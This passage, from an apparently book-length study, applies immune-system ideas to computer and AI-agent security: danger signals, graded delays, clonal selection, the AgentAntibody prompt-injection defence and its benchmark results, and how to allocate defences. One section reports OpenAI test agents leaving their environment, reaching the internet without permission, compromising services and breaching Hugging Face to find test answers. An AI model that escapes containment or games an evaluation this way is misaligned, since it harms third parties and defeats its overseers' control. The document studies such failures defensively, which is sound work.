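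Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, builds a similar rule into the wiring of AI agents. The design comes from gene regulation, where some circuits respond to a signal only if it persists. In the software version, an agent can't take an action until a second, independent approval arrives. Banu derives bounds on how many errors this suppresses, allowing for the possibility that both checks fail together. Banu limits the claim to interfaces, meaning what each part takes in and puts out, and doesn't hold that genes and agents work the same way.

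Banu has also written software that implements the ideas, with 1,813 tests and 116 examples. Such tests can show that a gate stays shut when an approval is missing, but not how often a real attacker would obtain both approvals or how often the gate would block useful work.

### Weighing damage against safety

Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer turned the danger model into a program called the dendritic cell algorithm in *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection* (2005). The algorithm checks which programs were active when things were going wrong. Unlike negative selection, it doesn't need a catalogue of normal behaviour.

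Greensmith and Aickelin's simplified version, from *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (2008), is the easiest to follow:

1. A population of artificial cells collects events, such as the identity of each program that makes a system call.
2. Each cell also reads a danger signal D, for example a burst of outgoing network traffic, and a safe signal S, for example a steady traffic rate.
3. After every reading, the cell adds D + S to one running total and D − 2S to another.
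4. When the D + S total reaches the cell's threshold, the cell stops collecting and reports. If the D − 2S total is above zero, it labels everything it collected as seen in danger.
5. The algorithm combines the reports on each program from many cells. Their thresholds differ, so they look at the same events over shorter and longer periods.

A cell with a threshold of 15 that reads D = 8 and S = 1, then D = 5 and S = 2, has totals of 16 and +7 and reports danger. If the first safe signal had been 5, the totals would have been 20 and −1, and the cell would have reported safety despite identical danger signals, because evidence of safety counts double. That weighting is cautious where false alarms are the main worry, but a poor choice where an attacker can fake normality.

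The 2005 paper tested the idea on a standard set of about 700 breast tumour records. The algorithm separated the two classes well when the records arrived in sorted order. Its mistakes came where the records switched from one class to the other, so it did worse when the classes alternated often. In a later experiment, Greensmith and Aickelin used it to detect a computer that was scanning a network for weak points. It found the scan, but it also flagged some harmless programs that were using the network at the same time, because it judges a program by what else is active when the program runs.

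Stibor, whose criticism of negative selection was described earlier, showed with Oates and colleagues in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (2009) that the algorithm combines its signals using a set of linear classifiers with parallel boundaries. The simplified version tests whether D is greater than 2S, and the boundary for that test is a straight line on a graph. Most of the intelligence is in the designer's choice of what to count as danger and safety. A simple rule with well-chosen signals can still be useful, though it then takes rather little from how dendritic cells work.

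### Slowing down instead of shutting down

The body also varies the strength of its response. Inflammation is mild around a splinter and severe around a spreading infection, and it subsides as the damage signals fade. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, gave a computer something similar. Their program, pH (short for process homeostasis), extends the system-call monitor from the previous section. It counts how many of a program's last 128 system calls were unusual, and delays the next call by an amount that doubles with each one. If n is the count,

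delay = 2<sup>n</sup> × base delay.

With a base delay of a hundredth of a second, the result is:

| Unusual calls among the last 128 | Delay before each new call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds |
| 5 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 5.5 minutes |
| 20 | 2.9 hours |

A user would hardly notice the delay from one odd call, and the program returns to normal speed once that call drops out of the last 128. Twenty unusual calls in succession slow an attack so much that it effectively stops, which gives a human hours to look at it. Nobody has to set an exact threshold for treating a program as compromised. In tests on Linux computers, pH stopped attacks on the remote-login program sshd and the mail program sendmail before the attacker gained control of the machine.

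Slowing a program for a long time can have the same effect as killing it, because the program may lose its network connection. The method also assumes that an attack consists of many small steps. An AI agent with access to a bank account can do all its damage in one transfer, and a delay that begins after the transfer is useless. For agents, the delay should come before irreversible actions, and it should depend on how much harm the action could do as well as how unusual it is.

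Banu proposes staged responses for agents as well. A monitoring component can retry a step or escalate it, and it halts the whole system when the number of such interventions grows too large for the length of the task. The evidence for counting interventions is modest. Banu cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which groups of agents averaged 9.4 routing decisions in failed runs on planning tasks and 7.3 in successful ones. That gap might help to identify a stuck agent, but it is of little use for detecting one that is competently doing something forbidden.

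### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents left the test environment and went looking for the answers to the test. Both companies later published accounts detailed enough to follow the response almost day by day.

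There had been signs of trouble at OpenAI for weeks. The table follows the technical report by OpenAI:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not become clear to the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
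| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI stopped the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

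The agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

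#### Detection by combining weak signals

Hugging Face's security system uses a language model to pick out the events in its logs that deserve attention. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system detected an intrusion by correlating several signals, none of which revealed it alone. A dendritic cell similarly combines evidence before it activates a T cell.

However, a later and fuller account, the IT firm noze's summary *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, reports that several layers of the defence produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came late. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems.

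The weekend timing probably made matters worse. According to noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

#### Safeguards that refused the defenders

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. They had taken about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company gave the logs to its own AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, gives a more measured estimate of about a day for work that used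 to take three or four.

However, the first attempt failed because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from being sent outside the company.

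The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only some of the secrets they had taken. After the switch, investigators decoded the traffic with GLM-5.2's help and found four times as many.

In immune terms, the safeguards responded to recognition alone. An exploit reads the same in a defender's log as in an attacker's plan, so a filter that looks only at the text must treat both alike. The two differ in context, such as who is asking and whether an intrusion has really occurred, but an attacker can invent that context. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that attackers in other recent cases had persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work. A useful second signal therefore has to come from a source outside the conversation that the requester doesn't control.

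OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which gives vetted organisations fuller use of its models for security work, is a signal of that kind. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme by 21 July, after the intrusion was over. An organisation that applies only once it is under attack will usually get access too late.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called for defenders everywhere to have powerful models without restrictions. The company was more careful in its own disclosure, writing that the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by AsiaOne, would replace uniform refusals with controlled access for different users. His approach seems better, because unrestricted models would have helped Hugging Face but would also help the next attacker, whereas vetting users in advance mostly helps defenders. It leaves out small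 organisations that nobody has vetted. For them, it is more practical to follow Hugging Face's advice to choose a capable model that runs on their own machines and test it before they need it.

### What a second signal and a graded response would have changed

The responders on 27 June traced the suspicious activity to a test in which agents were supposed to hack things, so they reasonably took it as normal. But no test permitted unauthorised internet access, which a team at OpenAI had seen a month earlier. Had the responders known this as well, they would have had good reason to stop the run. The company had its second signal, but nothing carried it to the responders. In the immune system, dendritic cells do that job by travelling to a lymph node.

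They also seem to have treated the decision as a choice between stopping the test and letting it continue. A graded response would have let them act on moderate suspicion. They could have limited traffic to the shared service that the agents were using as a message board, or cut it off for that one test. The agents later crashed the service with the volume of their traffic, so a limit that tightened as the traffic became stranger, as in pH, would probably have slowed them down. It is harder to say whether it would have prevented the break-in, because the agents kept finding other routes.

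By 5 July a service had broken, which was a clear danger signal, and OpenAI responded strongly. But it repaired the weaknesses and then restarted the tests within two days, with agents that were still inclined to look for new weaknesses. Ending the response when the visible damage ended was like ending an immune response as soon as a fever breaks, which would often leave the infection in place.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's new rules require responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, costimulation requires further evidence before a response goes ahead, as did the operator's confirmation in Hofmeyr and Forrest's network system. Pausing by default is reasonable for a test, where a needless pause wastes some computing time, but the same default would cause harm in a hospital or an electricity grid.

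OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdowns, and now monitors its models' written reasoning in many more settings. By its estimate, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. Outsiders haven't checked OpenAI's response in depth. METR (2026), a research organisation, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies.

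For Hugging Face, a strict two-signal rule might have made things worse. Several alarms had already gone off, and waiting over a weekend for someone to confirm them was part of the problem. It would have been better for one alarm to trigger a small, reversible step, such as narrowing the affected machine's access, and to save drastic measures for when several alarms agreed. Somebody also needs the authority to take those measures at once. The SANS Institute describes a post-mortem of the incident, which recommends deciding in advance who may shut an agent down.

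Horatau (2026), a security engineer, doubts in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the case needs any new theory. Horatau argues that OpenAI ran hostile code in an environment that wasn't built for it and gave every agent access to one shared service, which is an old mistake with well-known remedies. This is a fair point about prevention, and better isolation might well have made a response unnecessary. But Horatau's argument doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after three signs of trouble in six weeks, which was a failure to combine evidence and act on it.

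Neither company has published how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless. Without that number, nobody can tell whether stopping the test on 27 June would have been an obvious decision or one of many needless interruptions that month. The agents were also unusually easy to notice. The SANS Institute points out that they were loud and repetitive because nobody had told them to be stealthy. An agent that copied one file a day through a valid account might never produce two signals for a defender to combine.

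## Learning from attacks and remembering them

Hugging Face changed its alerting after the July incident, and OpenAI rewrote its rules for responders. A purely innate defence does not change in this way, so it responds to the tenth attack of a kind much as it did to the first. The adaptive immune system does change after an infection, and engineers have tried to copy this process.

### Match, copy, mutate, select, store

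As B cells multiply, they mutate and come to fit a microbe better, a process immunologists call affinity maturation. Most mutations make a receptor worse, but cells with the few improved receptors go on to form the memory, so a much smaller dose of the microbe can then start a response. Mutation slows in cells that already fit well, which protects good receptors from further random changes.

The clonal selection algorithm, or CLONALG, turns this process into a program. As de Castro and Von Zuben explain in *Learning and Optimization Using the Clonal Selection Principle* (2002), it has eight steps:

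1. Choose a pattern to learn and show it to every candidate detector.
2. Score how closely each candidate matches the pattern.
3. Select the best few.
4. Copy them, making more copies of the better ones.
5. Mutate the copies, changing the better ones less.
6. Score the mutated copies.
7. Compare the best copy with the detector that memory already holds for this pattern, and keep the better of the two.
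8. Replace the worst candidates outside memory with new random ones.

The number of copies depends on rank. If the best candidate gets 100 copies, the second gets 50 and the third 33. The program goes through these steps for every pattern and repeats the whole cycle many times.

In the first test, CLONALG had to learn eight characters, each drawn on a grid of 120 squares, and its memory converged on them after 250 cycles. This was a modest achievement, since a program could have just stored the eight pictures. The researchers had not yet added partial matching, which would let a stored detector recognise a distorted character. They also adapted the algorithm to search for good solutions, and it found the shortest route through 30 cities.

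The random newcomers in step 8 proved important. In one test, all the candidates started identical, and the program had to find five peaks of a mathematical function. It found three without newcomers and all five with enough of them. De Castro and Von Zuben suggest replacing 5 to 20 per cent of the candidates at a time, because a much higher share makes the search nearly random.

Immune biology contributes less to CLONALG than the name suggests. De Castro and Von Zuben acknowledge that it contains the main steps of evolutionary algorithms, which programmers had already modelled on natural selection.

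The method also requires a quick and easy way to score candidates. A program can test thousands of filter rules against a recorded attack overnight, but nobody can test a thousand versions of a banking regulation. Institutions have to choose a few revisions by argument, so they need to learn more from each incident than a B cell does.

### What to keep from an attack

A defence can remember an attack itself, a description of what made it work, or both. *From static to adaptive* (2025) presents a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to ignore its safety rules. The detector stores the internal states that past jailbreaks and harmless requests produced in a model, and compares each new request with both. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that separately stores jailbreak prompts and the strategies behind them. The prompts help it recognise known attacks quickly,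 and the strategies are meant to help it catch known types of attack when they are reworded.

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about what to store, because it tests a system with and without its general descriptions. The system, AgentAntibody, is designed to protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

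AgentAntibody focuses especially on attacks that fit the user's request. Suppose a user tells an agent to handle requests for a financial report, and an outsider emails to ask for a copy. Sending it would complete the task with the expected tool, so a defence that only checks actions against the task would allow it. But this user would want to be asked before an internal document leaves the company, even though they never said so. AgentAntibody tries to learn such unstated limits from experience.

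Its memory is a library of written records called antibodies. The one for this example contains:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Someone whose authorisation is unclear asks for private work material as if this were routine |
| Intent | Get the agent to disclose protected material |
| Mechanism | Present the disclosure as an ordinary step in handling requests |
| Effect on the goal | Advance the user's broad task while exploiting its silence about who may receive what |
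| Conditions that must hold | The material would leave its trusted circle, and the user's current instruction doesn't authorise that |
| Exclusions | The user has explicitly approved this disclosure, or the recipient is verified as an insider |
| Threshold | 0.75 |
| Response | Hold back the document, ask the user, and carry on with the rest of the task |
| History | How the record arose and how often it has been used |

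Intent, mechanism and effect together form the record's "epitope", the immunologists' word for the part of an antigen that an antibody binds. The record contains no names, addresses or wording from the original attack.

When new material arrives, the system extracts every passage that could influence the agent, including harmless ones. It shortlists antibodies with similar summaries, and a language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well each one's intent, mechanism and effect cover the passage. The system calculates

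confidence = (intent + mechanism + effect) / 3 × G,

where G is the share of the required conditions that hold, or zero if any exclusion applies. In the example, the three scores are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, and both conditions hold, so the confidence is 0.92. That exceeds the threshold of 0.75, and the agent asks the user before sending anything. If only one of the two conditions held, the confidence would be 0.46 and the antibody would do nothing. If the user had already approved the disclosure, it would be zero.

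### How an antibody changes

Users teach the system by marking individual actions as successful attacks or as false positives. The update depends on whether an antibody had influenced the action:

| What happened | Change to the library |
|---|---|
| An attack succeeded and no antibody matched | Create a new antibody from the attack |
| An attack succeeded although an antibody matched | Strengthen the response first, and broaden recognition only if the case clearly calls for it |
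| An antibody blocked something harmless | Narrow it by adding an exclusion, tightening its description or raising its threshold |
| An antibody blocked something and the user said nothing | Record the event, and add a condition only if it recurs in incidents involving different people or documents |
| No antibody matched and the user said nothing | No change |

The caution about silence is sensible, because a system that counted everything it blocked as a real attack would become more confident in its own mistakes.

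A validator checks every proposed change before it enters the library. It confirms that the user's label permits that kind of change, and removes names, web addresses and other details from the parts used for recognition. After a successful attack, it also rewords the attack, replaces specific details with placeholders, and checks that the antibody still recognises it. Finally, it replays the case. A new antibody must catch the attack that got through, and a narrowed one must let the harmless action pass. If any check fails, the library stays unchanged.

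The replay covers only the case that prompted the change. An exclusion that fixes a false positive could therefore let through an attack that the antibody previously caught. Replaying older attacks as well would be an obvious addition.

AgentAntibody is also less like a B cell than its vocabulary implies. A language model proposes one deliberate change, much as an engineer would after an incident, and the validator accepts or rejects it, whereas B cells produce many random variants that compete.

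### How well AgentAntibody learned

Weng and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. AgentDojo is a widely used set of tasks for agents with tools. AgentDyn has longer, open-ended tasks in which instructions from outsiders are sometimes useful. LatentBoundaryBench is the team's own set of 200 cases about unstated limits. Together the benchmarks supplied nine simulated jobs, such as office work, banking and shopping, with 80 attacks on each. Each of four models was tested as the agent, while GPT-4o-mini always ran the defence.

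The library started empty, and the researchers scored each attack before the system could learn from it. Averaged over the three benchmarks, 35.0 per cent of the first 5 attacks succeeded, compared with about 4 per cent of the remaining 75. The overall success rate was 6.1 per cent. By the end, the library held an average of just 2.44 antibodies.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the final results were:

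| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | With AgentAntibody | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | With AgentAntibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 46.6% | 3.8% | 44.5% | 57.5% |
| AgentDyn | 58.8% | 11.7% | 41.4% | 42.8% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 99.4% | 2.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

Some rival defences stopped as many attacks but also kept the agent from doing much of its work. With this model, InjecGuard blocked every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 19.5 per cent of its tasks. AgentAntibody avoids this by restricting one action at a time. When the researchers made it abandon the whole task after a match, completion on AgentDojo fell from 57.5 to 13.8 per cent.

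Another experiment replaced the general descriptions with the exact text of past attacks. The attack success rate rose from 3.8 to 10.4 per cent on AgentDojo, from 11.7 to 27.5 per cent on AgentDyn, and from 2.5 to 100 per cent on LatentBoundaryBench, where remembering the exact words gave no protection.

The comparison with rivals is less convincing on LatentBoundaryBench, where AgentAntibody's lead was largest, because the benchmark tests for limits that nobody had told the rivals about and that they could not learn. Those limits would fit into four short rules, such as "ask me before paying someone new", so a fairer rival would have been an agent whose user had written the rules down. Each simulated job involves only two of the four limits, which helps to explain why so few antibodies were enough.

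The system's main weakness is that it creates an antibody only after an attack has succeeded and the user has noticed and reported it. In the experiments, the benchmark's scoring program played the user and reported successful attacks immediately and accurately, up to a limit of ten reports per job. A real user might discover a leaked report months later or never. With Gemini-3.1-Flash on AgentDyn, 18.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, or about 15 per job, so some went unreported even in the experiments.

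The attacks also came from a fixed list, so no attacker studied the antibodies to get around them or tried to plant false lessons in the library.

A "vaccine" of antibodies written in advance can reduce the need for early victims. Three experienced users of AI agents, who hadn't seen the attacks, each wrote three starting antibodies per job from general security knowledge. The average success rate over all 80 attacks then fell to 2.0 per cent. But on AgentDyn, the GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate on ordinary tasks with no attack fell from 53.3 to 42.5 per cent, so these general precautions interfered more with legitimate work.

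### Two broader designs without experiments

AgentAntibody protects one user's agent against one kind of attack. Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose an architecture for all of an agent's defences. It has six layers:

- L0: hardware that proves an agent's identity
- L1: barriers that isolate risky operations before the agent reasons about them
- L2: fast rules and checks for known signs of attack
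- L3: defences that the agent learns from new attacks
- L4: checks on how agents deal with one another
- L5: a network through which agents share what they have learned

The learned defences are again called vaccines. Some are ordinary rules, prompts or lists of permissions. Others, such as steering vectors and LoRA adapters, change how the model itself works. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push it away from harmful reasoning. A LoRA adapter is a small, removable adjustment to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

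In the proposed learning loop, an agent searches records of its own failures for signs of an attack and drafts several small defensive changes. A "Thymus Simulator" tests each change on a growing collection of harmless behaviour and rejects it if its "Autoimmunity Rate", the share of that behaviour it blocks, is too high. The agent installs the changes that pass, monitors how they perform, and eventually builds them into its weights.

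The simulator would address a gap in AgentAntibody, whose validator checks only the case at hand. But Shen and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual framework and haven't tested it in large-scale experiments. Their claim that vaccines inside the model resist manipulation better than written rules is therefore unproven. Such vaccines would also be harder to inspect, whereas a person who has to justify a blocked payment can read an AgentAntibody record. And a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't alter its weights to add vaccines.

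Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, go further and propose "safe-by-coevolution", in which a model's safety training continues as long as its abilities grow. A fast safety model filters inputs and outputs, and passes difficult cases to a slower model that reasons about them and keeps a long-term memory of failures. Both train in a "safety wind tunnel", where one program invents attacks and another judges the responses. Real incidents keep the invented attacks realistic. If the system crosses a threshold for serious danger, its operators halt it and rebuild from an earlier version they trust.

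The most useful idea here is to learn from simulated attacks, which need no victims. The theoretical argument is much weaker. Sun and colleagues assume that some system is safe at the start and that a process exists which keeps every upgrade of a safe system safe. It follows by induction that the system stays safe for ever, but showing that such a process exists is nearly the whole problem. If each upgrade had a 99 per cent chance of preserving safety, the chance of getting through 100 upgrades safely would be only about 37 per cent. The paper is a position paper with no experiments.

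### How to divide a limited defence

A body has room for a limited number of lymphocytes, just as an agency can pay only so many investigators. In *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014) worked out how an immune system should divide its receptors between common and rare threats.

Let Q be the probability that the next infection comes from a particular threat, and P the share of receptors that recognise it. The microbe meets an average of 1/P receptors before one recognises it. In the simplest case, harm grows in proportion to the number of these meetings, so

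expected harm = Q<sub>1</sub>/P<sub>1</sub> + Q<sub>2</sub>/P<sub>2</sub> + Q<sub>3</sub>/P<sub>3</sub> + …

The shares must add up to one. At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one threat to another brings no gain, so Q/P<sup>2</sup> must be equal for all threats. P is therefore proportional to the square root of Q.

Suppose that three threats account for 90, 9 and 1 per cent of attacks. The square roots are about 9.5, 3 and 1, which gives shares of about 70, 22 and 7 per cent:

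| Allocation | Common threat | Less common threat | Rare threat | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to frequency | 90% | 9% | 1% | 3.0 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| Square-root rule | 70% | 22% | 7% | 1.8 |

Dividing the defence budget in proportion to how often each type of attack occurs does no better than ignoring frequency. Dividing it in proportion to the square root of frequency results in about 40 per cent less harm than either method.

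A planner should multiply each threat's frequency by the damage it does per attack before taking the square root. If the rare threat did 100 times as much damage per attack as the others, its share would rise from 7 to about 44 per cent, slightly more than the common threat's.

The best allocation also depends on how harm grows while a threat goes undetected. If it grows with the cube of the number of meetings, the shares become about 53, 30 and 17 per cent, because even a rare threat does great harm if it is detected late. If harm instead occurs all at once after a certain delay, the rarest threats may get no receptors, since a small share would seldom catch them in time. It may be better to spend money on preventing such attacks than on detecting them.

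Each real receptor recognises a range of similar antigens. Mayer and colleagues found that, as a result, the best repertoire has relatively few types of receptor, spaced so that together they cover the whole range of antigens. AgentAntibody likewise uses a small library of general descriptions.

The model assumes the frequencies are known and constant. That simplification is reasonable for some microbes, but human attackers can look for whatever a defender has neglected.

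### How quickly to learn and forget

In practice, a defender has to estimate from experience how common each threat is. *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a statistical forecasting problem. In the paper's model, the immune system in effect keeps a count for each threat, adds one at every encounter, and lets the counts drift back towards their starting values as the world changes. The estimated frequency of a threat is its share of the total count.

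A single attack should therefore change an inexperienced defender's mind more than an experienced one's. Suppose two defenders both believe that a certain attack makes up 1 per cent of all attacks, but one has a total count of 10 and the other 1,000. After one more such attack, the first should raise its estimate to 10 per cent and the second to only 1.1 per cent.

Forgetting is useful in this model because old evidence becomes misleading. When encounters are frequent, the ideal length of memory is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the time over which threats change to the rate of encounters. If threats change four times as fast, memory should last half as long. It should also last half as long if encounters become four times as frequent, because the defender then has plenty of fresh evidence.

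Memory can be valuable even though the number of possible threats is enormous, because its value depends on how many are present at a given time. In the model, memory roughly halves the harm from an infection once the number of encounters is similar to the number of threats present.

A defender must also decide whether to adjust an old memory or build a new one. *Affinity maturation for an optimal balance between long-term immune coverage* (Chardès, Vergassola and colleagues, 2021) models this as a trade-off between protection against future strains and the energy needed to reorganise the B cells. It found that reusing memory from an earlier strain can save energy while still giving good protection. In AI defence, extending an existing rule to cover a similar attack can likewise be better than writing a new one.

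### When learning is worth it

Learning isn't always the best strategy. *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2015) compared populations with different kinds of immunity over many generations. Permanent protection works well but burdens the body even when no threat is present. An adaptive defence is almost no burden between threats, but the body suffers more harm before the defence takes effect.

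In the paper's main example, an infection does 3 units of harm to an unprotected individual. Full permanent protection does 1 unit of harm in every generation, whether or not the threat appears. An adaptive defence does no harm until the threat appears, and then does 1.8 units. With these figures, for threats that come and go quickly, the adaptive defence is best if the threat is present less than about 38 per cent of the time, and permanent protection is best if it is present more than about 71 per cent of the time. In between, the best strategy is to maintain a partial defence and strengthen it when needed, as the body does with natural killer cells.

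For threats that persist over many generations, the best strategy can be to protect only some individuals at any one time. Some bacteria do this by switching protective traits on and off at random.

Applied to AI, the model suggests that daily attacks warrant permanent safeguards, such as a confirmation call before a company changes a supplier's bank details. For unusual attacks that take a different form each time, a small, versatile team that can grow quickly makes more sense. The model assumes, however, that enough of the population survives each attack to benefit from the response.

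### Memory in institutions

None of this research studied institutions, but it suggests some ways to design their memory, which consists mainly of incident databases, rules and experienced people.

An incident database should record how an attack worked as well as what happened. Suppose a hospital's AI agent sends patient files to an impostor. Recording the impostor's name and address will help only if the same person tries again. It would be more useful to record that the agent released private data because it accepted a claim of identity made in the request itself. The hospital could then check its other agents for the same fault. The database should also include needless interruptions, as AgentAntibody does, because if staff report only successful attacks, every lesson will be a reason to tighten the rules.

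Counts from such a database can understate attacks that are hard to notice. Ransomware victims receive a demand for payment, but a quiet theft of data may never be recorded. Dividing a budget in proportion to reported incidents would therefore leave too little for the less noticeable attacks.

A post-incident review can serve the same function as mutation and selection in the immune system. Reviewers can draft several versions of a revised rule and test each one on the latest incident, older incidents and a sample of ordinary work. Tests on older incidents show whether the revision reopens a gap, and tests on ordinary work show what it would obstruct. Reviewers should also weigh the incident against what they already knew. One dramatic failure is strong evidence about a new technology, but it should have less influence in a field with decades of good records.

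Institutions forget in ways that the models don't include. Sometimes knowledge doesn't reach the person who needs it. For example, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month before the on-call staff decided to let the test continue. Experienced people also leave, and successors who find a rule with no explanation may drop it because it seems pointless, or keep it long after the threat has gone. Recording the reason for each rule, with a date for reconsidering it, makes both mistakes less likely.

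Success can also cause forgetting. When a safeguard works, the harm it guards against doesn't occur, and after several quiet years the safeguard looks like a waste of money. The body keeps some of its protection against a microbe for decades without being exposed to it again, because memory cells divide to replace those that die. An institution can preserve its knowledge in a similar way by training replacements before people leave and by rehearsing old incidents.

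Deliberate forgetting should apply to active defences rather than to records. Records cost little to keep, but every active defence takes up staff time and slows legitimate work. An agency can therefore retire a defence when a type of attack disappears and keep the records in case it returns.

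## Passing protection from the first victim to everyone else

When a person dies, almost all of their immune memory is lost. A mother passes some antibodies to her baby, but they fade within months, and the baby's own lymphocytes have to build up immune memory from the beginning. A society can do much better, because one organisation can copy a defence that another learned from being attacked. For example, the records that AgentAntibody learns are short texts, so one user's agent could in principle load another user's records in seconds.

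Copying a remedy is only one step. Somebody also has to notice the first attack, work out the remedy, check that it is safe and deliver it to people, who then have to install it. IBM tried to automate nearly the whole sequence in the 1990s.

### IBM's Digital Immune System

In the early 1990s, experts wrote the remedy for each new computer virus by hand. This was fast enough because a virus usually took months to spread around the world, about as long as updates took to reach users. In *The Future of Fighting Viruses*, Bussa traces the idea of automating this work to David Chess, an IBM researcher, in 1991. Two years later, Chess, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White used epidemic models to argue that central reporting could keep outbreaks small, provided one report led to a clean-up of every infected machine.

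By 1997, IBM had a working prototype, which went through six steps:

1. Detect. Each PC stores a small fingerprint of every program. If a program changes, the antivirus software tries to rebuild the original from the altered version. Success strongly suggests a virus, because a virus usually keeps its host intact in order to stay hidden, while an ordinary update can't be reversed in this way.
2. Capture. The PC encrypts a sample and sends it to an administrator, who can check it for confidential material before it goes to IBM.
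3. Provoke. The laboratory runs the virus in an isolated environment full of decoy programs, so that it infects them.
4. Derive. Software compares the decoys before and after infection and finds the parts of the virus that never vary. From these it picks a signature of 16 to 24 bytes that is unlikely to occur in legitimate software, judging by a collection of about 20,000 ordinary programs. It also works out how to remove the virus.
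5. Test. The signature must match every sample and none of the ordinary programs, and the removal procedure must restore every decoy to working order.
6. Distribute. IBM returns the remedy to the infected PC, the administrator passes it to the organisation's other machines, and other customers download it.

The analysis usually took less than two minutes for a virus that infected program files, and about five for one that hid in a document's macros. IBM expected that an organisation would update 1,000 machines in under half an hour, and that customers elsewhere would have protection within hours if they downloaded updates often. The prototype detected about 99 per cent of new program-file viruses, excluding a type that destroyed its host and had never spread successfully. It detected only 65 per cent of macro viruses, which spread through the documents that people were starting to email to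 each other.

Symantec, an antivirus company, licensed the technology and launched its own Digital Immune System in May 1999. By then the name covered Symantec's other products and Intel's tools for managing office computers as well as IBM's virus analysis, according to *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System* (Bekker, 1999). The first product to use IBM's technology went on sale in October 2000, according to Bussa. It included gateways that compared each new sample with files the laboratory had already examined, so that a flood of reports about one virus wouldn't overwhelm the laboratory. A human took over if the automatic analysis failed.

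Bussa pointed out that the system couldn't restore files that a virus had destroyed, that it might not cope with a new kind of virus, and that a single analysis centre was an obvious target. Antivirus companies now routinely use automatic analysis and frequent updates, so the basic idea succeeded, though few people remember the system's name.

### The race between spread and cure

Whether two minutes is fast depends on how quickly the virus spreads. Suppose that compromised systems double every 10 minutes and a fix takes 3 hours to arrive. That allows 18 doublings, so one compromised system becomes 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000. If the number doubled once a month, it would barely grow in 3 hours.

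| Doubling time | Fix arrives after | Doublings | Systems compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 hours | 18 | about 262,000 |
| 10 minutes | 2 hours | 12 | about 4,100 |
| 20 minutes | 3 hours | 9 | about 500 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 | 8 |

Delivering the fix an hour sooner reduces the damage by a factor of 64. Halving the speed of the attack reduces it by a factor of about 500, even if the fix arrives no sooner. Crude measures that only slow an attack, such as limits on new connections, can therefore greatly reduce the damage while specialists work on a specific remedy. Innate immunity similarly slows an infection while lymphocytes prepare a specific response.

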